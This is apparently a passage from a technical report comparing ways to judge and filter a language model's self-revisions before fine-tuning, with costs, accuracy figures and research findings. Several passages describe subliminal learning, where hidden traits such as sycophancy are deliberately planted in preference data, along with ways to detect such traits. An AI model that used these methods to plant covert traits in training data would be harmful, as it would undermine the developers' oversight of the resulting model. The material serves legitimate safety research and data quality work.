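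*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on an unrelated judge model. In some of its experiments, the student wrote the text and the teacher assessed it, as in a filter. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of them the effect was stronger than with a teacher built on the student's own base model.

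But the teacher gave its probability for every possible next token, including animal names, at every position. That is far more information than a verdict. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving out the animal names almost eliminated the transfer from a small model to a larger one. Most of the models were also much smaller than today's assistants.

Preference data made of ordinary text is a more realistic concern. Aden-Ali and colleagues used the lean to select pairs from existing preference datasets, and models trained on those pairs acquired the intended trait. In one case, a model answered in Spanish although the original dataset contained no Spanish. The method also worked on models from different families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also reports that traits in data selected this way can pass to a different student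 model.

Those researchers were trying to plant a trait, so they kept only the pairs that leaned furthest towards it. When Feng and colleagues used the method on pairs from the question site Stack Exchange, they kept the top 5% of those that leaned towards the trait. A filter that keeps 72% of revisions, mostly for other reasons, selects far less strongly for any one trait. Aden-Ali and colleagues also expect the method to work less well for SFT than for preference training, because SFT datasets are often less varied.

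Ordinary text can also contain faint clues that any model could learn from. Feng and colleagues examined a dataset written by a teacher model with a strong preference for Catholicism. Other researchers had already removed every reference to Catholicism they could detect, but about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When a stricter judge filtered a newly generated version of the dataset, one student model named Catholicism about half as often. An outside judge with a similar leaning might prefer revisions containing such words, much as it might prefer markdown, and choosing a judge from a different model family would then offer little protection.

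### How far the results apply to a revision filter

Neither study of judges used ordinary answers. A judge has little to assess in a list of random numbers, so a faint preference can decide which list ranks higher. In the warfarin example, the judge should choose mainly on whether the answer warns about bleeding, so a hidden preference should matter less. But it could still decide the choice when the draft and the revision are almost equally good.

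Both studies also scored texts in an unusual way, using the probability the judge assigned to each text, except in the pairwise test by Magistrali and colleagues. Most developers use the judge's written verdict instead. If a judge's preference for elephants slightly raises the probability it assigns to a list of numbers, the judge won't necessarily call that list better.

It is unclear how the results would change with larger models. The judges had at most 8 billion parameters, and Magistrali and colleagues note that ordinary subliminal learning is weaker in small, open models such as theirs. The effect might therefore be stronger with a frontier generator and a related judge.

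The researchers also gave every judge its trait on purpose, so they knew what to look for. An off-the-shelf judge may have many slight, unlisted preferences, and no one has measured how strongly these pass through its verdicts. For a single SFT run on filtered revisions, this risk looks small compared with the risk of a judge accepting wrong answers. It justifies choosing the less closely related of two equally good judges, but not accepting a much weaker one.

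### Checking for a hidden trait

Kim and Choi propose testing a judge before training. The developer instructs the judge first to love harshness, then to love gentleness, and compares its scores on a sample of the generator's texts. The developer then calculates whether the texts favoured by the harsh judge would push the generator towards harshness. On the rude, harsh and persuasive judges, this test identified the three combinations where no trait passed to the generator, and the direction in which the other generators began to move. But it requires access to the generator's parameters and to the judge's probabilities for the texts, and the developer has to name the trait in advance.

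*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method that starts from the preference data and searches for an instruction describing the hidden trait. The method recovered such instructions from data that the researchers had selected to carry traits such as sycophancy, but an ordinary filter's data would probably contain a much weaker signal.

The developer can also test the trained generator, preferably with more than direct questions. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. A second copy trained on revisions chosen by an unrelated judge is a better comparison than the generator before training, because training changes the generator's preferences for other reasons too. The developer would have to pay for a second judging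 pass and a second training run.

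## Substitutes for a strong outside judge on every revision

The costs described so far apply when one strong outside judge reads every draft and revision. A developer can lower one of these costs, usually while raising another, by saving the strong judge for difficult pairs, replacing it with several small judges or one trained for the job, or doing without it.

### Escalating the doubtful pairs

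In a *cascade*, a cheap judge decides the pairs it is confident about and passes the rest to a strong judge. Suppose Claude Haiku 4.5 judges all 50,000 pairs in both orders for $350, and the developer escalates 20% of them to GPT-6.2 Astra. Those 10,000 pairs cost $560, so the total is $910 instead of $2,800. As a share of the strong judge's bill, the saving is

$$\text{saving} = 1 - e - \frac{C_{\text{cheap}}}{C_{\text{strong}}}$$

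where $e$ is the share of pairs escalated and each $C$ is the cost of judging everything with that judge. Here the saving is 67.5%. It falls to 17.5% if the cheap judge passes on 70% of the pairs, and above 87.5% the cascade costs more than the strong judge alone.

The developer has to decide how confident the judge must be for its verdict to be accepted. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set this threshold using about 500 pairs that people had already judged. They started with a very high threshold and lowered it gradually, each time calculating a cautious upper bound on how often the judge disagreed with people on pairs that met the threshold. They stopped before the bound passed their chosen limit. If new pairs resemble the labelled ones, the disagreement rate among accepted verdicts stays within that limit with 90% probability.

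On real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. A cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 80.2% at 21.5% of the cost, but it judged only 77.6% of the pairs. At that rate, the developer in the running example would have to drop 11,200 of the 50,000 pairs or pay people to judge them.

The models' stated probabilities were overconfident, so Jung and colleagues showed each judge examples of several people's past choices, asked it once per simulated person and averaged the answers. This made the confidence figures more accurate. With a target of 85% agreement, going from one simulated person to five raised the share of pairs with a verdict from 60.9% to 63.2%, but the extra calls raised the cost from 0.66 to 2.8 times that of a single GPT-4 pass.

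The models in that study are old. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a current cascade that starts with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. JEV costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so the pass in the running example would cost $8.40. On 1,610 pairs, the cascade escalated 31% to GPT-6 Astra and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost.

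The saving depended on the task. The cascade escalated 25% of pairs on ordinary preferences and 65% on difficult knowledge, mathematics and coding questions. In a live test on two further sets of correctness questions, it matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but escalated 74% of pairs, which saved only a quarter of the fee. A developer whose generator mostly makes mistakes that are hard to judge should budget for the higher escalation rates.

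A developer who judges each pair in both orders could escalate those where the two verdicts differ. This needs no probabilities, but it would miss many errors. JEV's verdict changed with the order on only 95 of 1,850 pairs, while its single verdicts were wrong on nearly 190, so this method could have caught at most about half of the errors.

Cascades also fail when the weaker judge is confident but wrong. JEV's error rate on its most confident verdicts was 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% when the worse answer was. The bad warfarin revision was longer and friendlier than its draft, so it might never reach the strong judge.

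Even if a cheaper judge passed a revision on to the strong judge, the strong judge might make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV with three inexpensive language models on nine datasets with human ratings. On the errors JEV was most confident about, the other models gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Cascades that started with JEV beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

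Both studies support using escalation to save money, but only Li and colleagues found large gains in accuracy over the cheap judge. Those gains came mainly on questions where the strong judge could work out an answer that JEV couldn't. A second judge may help less on matters of opinion.

A cascade is still subject to the strong provider's terms, which have no exemption for small jobs. It also needs human labels to set its threshold. Li and colleagues found that, with about 100 labels, choosing the threshold with the best sample accuracy carried about a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Choosing by a cautious lower bound instead cut the risk to about 5%.

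### Panels of small judges

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller models from different companies, in the hope that the models' mistakes and biases would differ enough to cancel out.

The benefit depends on how independent the mistakes are. Take the weak judge from the earlier invented cases, which keeps 80% of good revisions and 40% of bad ones, and suppose 80% of revisions are good. Here are the results for three such judges:

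| Rule | Mistakes | Purity | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | – | 88.9% | 72% |
| Majority of three | Independent | 91.1% | 79% |
| All three must accept | Independent | 97.0% | 42% |
| Either rule | Identical | 88.9% | 72% |

The mistakes of judges on real panels are correlated but not identical. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings on all seven datasets that used graded scales. On essays by language learners, average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and people, where 1 is perfect agreement. On five of the seven datasets, even the pair of judges with the lowest agreement agreed with each other more than any judge agreed with people. A unanimous panel can therefore be wrong, and a developer shouldn't treat its agreement as a substitute for human labels.

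Weak members can also worsen a panel's performance. In *Auto-PRE*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) compared panels with GPT-4 on three pairwise tasks. A panel that included every candidate did slightly better than GPT-4 on summaries (74.0% against 73.7%) but worse on open-ended questions (75.4% against 78.2%) and dialogue (74.1% against 80.9%).

They then required candidate judges to pass an automatic test. A judge had to give consistent verdicts when the answers swapped places, prefer a plain answer to the right question over a polished answer to a different one, and show more confidence on easy comparisons than on hard ones. The resulting panel scored 74.6%, 78.2% and 81.6% on the three tasks, matching or slightly beating GPT-4 on each. The test needs no human labels, so a developer could run it before using any judge, alone or in a panel.

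In the running example, a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $868, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's bill. But the developer must then comply with three sets of terms, and a provider could retire any of the three judges. The panel can outvote a judge that has a bias the others lack, such as a preference for emojis, but it can't correct a bias they all share. Judges from several companies have favored markdown, for example.

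### Judges trained for the job

A developer can also use a small model trained specifically to judge. Li and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 on their own machines. On ordinary preferences, it picked the better answer 94.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra. On the difficult correctness questions, it was right only 71.1% of the time, compared with 93.1% for GPT-6. When the worse answer was the more elaborate one, Skywork was right 70.6% of the time and GPT-6 90.1%.

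A small trained judge may be enough to filter for tone or helpfulness, but it is a poor choice for catching well-written factual errors.

Judges like JEV have made this option very cheap. Perplexity's Decider, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, also returns only probabilities and costs $0.02 per million input tokens, so the whole pass would cost $4. Rao and Callison-Burch compared it with the three inexpensive language models in 27 tests. It was significantly more accurate in eight and significantly less accurate in five. They had the models apply separate criteria, so the results may not carry over to choosing between a draft and a revision.

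Training a judge in-house takes data. GPT-6.2 Astra's verdicts on 5,000 pairs, each judged in both orders, cost $280, but using them as training targets makes the contract question harder than using them only to filter revisions.

One substitute is to have a model make its own training data. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, did this with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads images and text. For open-ended questions, the model wrote an answer and a second version with deliberate errors, such as a wrong number of objects. For questions with a definite answer, the model answered many times, and the researchers paired the most common answer with a different one.

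The researchers knew which answer in each pair was supposed to be better, so they could check the model's judgments. They kept its reasoning only when it chose the better answer in both orders of presentation, trained it on that reasoning and repeated the process. After four rounds, its score on one benchmark rose from 0.383 to 0.538, about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.536) and a Llama model eight times its size (0.539). On a second benchmark, its score rose only from 0.499 to 0.539, well below both of those models, and its judgment of safety hardly improved.

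A generator can produce the training data for a judge, which avoids paying for an outside judge's verdicts or for human preferences. To train a text filter, for example, the generator could write a good answer about warfarin and then make a worse version by removing the warning about bleeding. But a model can only deliberately insert mistakes that it recognises as mistakes. If the generator treats ibuprofen as safe to take with warfarin, a judge trained this way will probably make the same error. Voting has the same weakness, because the most common answer may be wrong.

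### Labelling pairs without a judge

Preference training requires a label for which of two texts is better, and sometimes their origin is a good enough guide. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tested this by labelling pairs according to the size of the model that wrote each text. Two Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, answered about 265,000 prompts. The researchers always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen, then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had previously received only supervised fine-tuning.

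They compared this with the same pairs relabelled by GPT-4o, and with Tülu 3's original preference data, whose answers came from much stronger models and whose labels came from GPT-4o.

| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 57.2 |
| Small models' answers, labelled by size | 63.4 |
| Small models' answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

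The labels by size matched GPT-4o's labels 80.5% of the time. They were free, whereas GPT-4o's labels for the original data cost about $10,000. They also avoided GPT-4o's apparent preference for longer answers, which had made the trained model's answers about 200 characters longer.

This works because DPO learns from the difference between two texts, so neither has to be very good. In a toy experiment, a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold sections per answer wrote 81.1 after DPO training to prefer answers with three over answers with two. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers with three sections instead reduced the count to 4.4.

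To use the same idea on self-revisions, a developer would label every revision as chosen and every draft as rejected. If 80% of revisions are improvements, 20% of the labels are wrong, which is close to the share of size labels that GPT-4o disputed. That makes the approach worth trying, though the study didn't train on drafts and revisions. As with the bold sections, if revisions are consistently longer than their drafts, training may push the model's answers well past the length of any revision.

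Model size was not always a good guide either. Training Tülu 3 to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter model over those from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse, and the method worked best when the two answers differed clearly in quality. Training also lowered average resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 90.1 to 74.7 with the best small-model data and to 79.1 with the original data. The researchers suspect that the larger Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, in which case the data labeled the less safe model's answers as better.

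Without a filter, supervised fine-tuning would copy the bad revisions along with the good ones, and labelling by origin doesn't prevent this. If another company's models write the answers, the developer is training on those models' output, so their licences matter even without a judge.

### Checks by programs and by people

A program can do some of the judging at almost no cost, by running a revision's code against tests or comparing the final number in a calculation with a known answer. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for choosing judges that leaves such checks to code and gives language models only what a written rubric can define. If a fifth of the prompts in the running example have checkable answers, using code for them cuts GPT-6.2 Astra's bill by $560 and avoids both the model's preferences and its terms of use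 on those prompts.

Programs are less reliable when they first have to find the answer in a longer text. Li and colleagues had JEV extract the final choice from replies to multiple-choice questions so that code could compare it with the correct one. This method agreed with the human labels 86.0% of the time, compared with 91.3% when JEV judged the replies directly, though the sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. A program that checks whether a revision about warfarin contains the word "bleeding" would also accept "there is no risk of bleeding".

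For everything else, people can check a sample. This doesn't replace the judge, but it shows how far to trust one. The developer should sample kept and dropped revisions separately. Let $Y$ be the yield, $u$ the share of good revisions in the kept sample and $w$ the share in the dropped sample. Then

$$p = Yu + (1-Y)w \qquad t = \frac{Yu}{p} \qquad f = \frac{Y(1-u)}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of all revisions that are good, and $t$ and $f$ are the judge's true and false accept rates. Suppose the judge keeps 72% of revisions, and people find 178 good ones among 200 kept and 114 among 200 dropped. Then $p$ is 0.80, $t$ is 0.80 and $f$ is 0.40. The purity estimate of 89% is accurate to within about four points either way. If the developer checked only the kept revisions, they would know the purity but not that more than half of the dropped revisions were good.

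Human raters cost far more per item than model judges. Yang and colleagues estimated that human scoring of 2,000 answers would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, compared with $78 for two model judges. At that rate, 400 human labels cost $1,000 to $1,500, more than many of the judging costs above. The raters also need to work without seeing the judge's verdicts. DeShong and colleagues recommend this for the expert stage of their procedure, which they have not yet carried out.

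Human labels can be wrong too. Li and colleagues had a person recheck 26 factual answers that both JEV and GPT-6 seemed to have misjudged, and the evidence didn't support the benchmark's label for 24 of them. When the judge and the first rater disagree, a developer should have a second person check the case before concluding that the judge is wrong.

### Making self-judging fairer

The last option is to keep the generator as the judge and reduce its bias. The simplest step is to ask for its judgment in a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code to fix software bugs and then rate whether the code was correct. They measured how often a working fix got a higher rating than a failing one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.99 when the code appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message, 0.92 when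 the model rated its code later in the same conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single response.

Most of the damage came from models overrating code that didn't work, the mistake a filter most needs to avoid. Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias was much weaker when models rated code by others, so a developer who tests self-judging on someone else's text may miss it.

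A smaller study found less benefit from reviewing in a fresh session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, inserted 150 errors into 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same model look for them. On a measure lowered by both missed errors and false alarms, reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% and single reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%. Because the errors were inserted afterwards, the model had not already committed to them, which may be why a fresh session helped less.

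Judging revisions in a fresh conversation has little downside. It costs nothing extra and may save money, because the judge doesn't have to reread the critique.

Hiding who wrote a text is harder, since models can recognise their own writing without a label. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then recognised their own answers less often and were less likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong. But when the judge rewrote the competing answer in its own style, the bias grew. The judges seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with once the two no longer differed in style.

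Having judges compare answers on one quality at a time instead of overall can also reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues found that this cut it by 31.5% on average. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict is less reliable. Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced the bias in some cases but increased it in several Qwen models.

Most of these methods do reduce the bias, but a generator that believes the bad warfarin revision is correct will still accept it.

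### The substitutes compared

The bills below are for the 50,000 pairs in the running example, at full price where a provider charges.

| Substitute | Bill | Provider terms | Wrong verdicts | Taste passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra on every pair | $2,800 | Apply | Depend on the task | The judge's |
| Escalating 20% of pairs | $910 | Apply for both judges | Few more, if the cheap judge knows when it is unsure | Mostly the cheap judge's |
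| Panel of three small judges | $868 | Apply for all three | Shared mistakes remain | Shared tastes remain |
| Small trained judge | From $4, plus any training | Depend on whose verdicts trained it | Many on hard questions | Sometimes stronger than a large judge's |
| Labels by origin (preference training only) | $0 | None for judging | One for every bad revision | Any consistent difference between the texts |
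| Programmatic checks | Almost $0 | None | Few, but only some answers are checkable | Little |
| People checking 400 revisions | $1,000–$1,500 on top of the judge's bill | None | Measured, not removed | Visible if raters look for it |
| Self-judging in a fresh conversation | $383 if the generator is DeepSeek V4-Pro | Only the generator's own | The generator's blind spots remain | The generator's |
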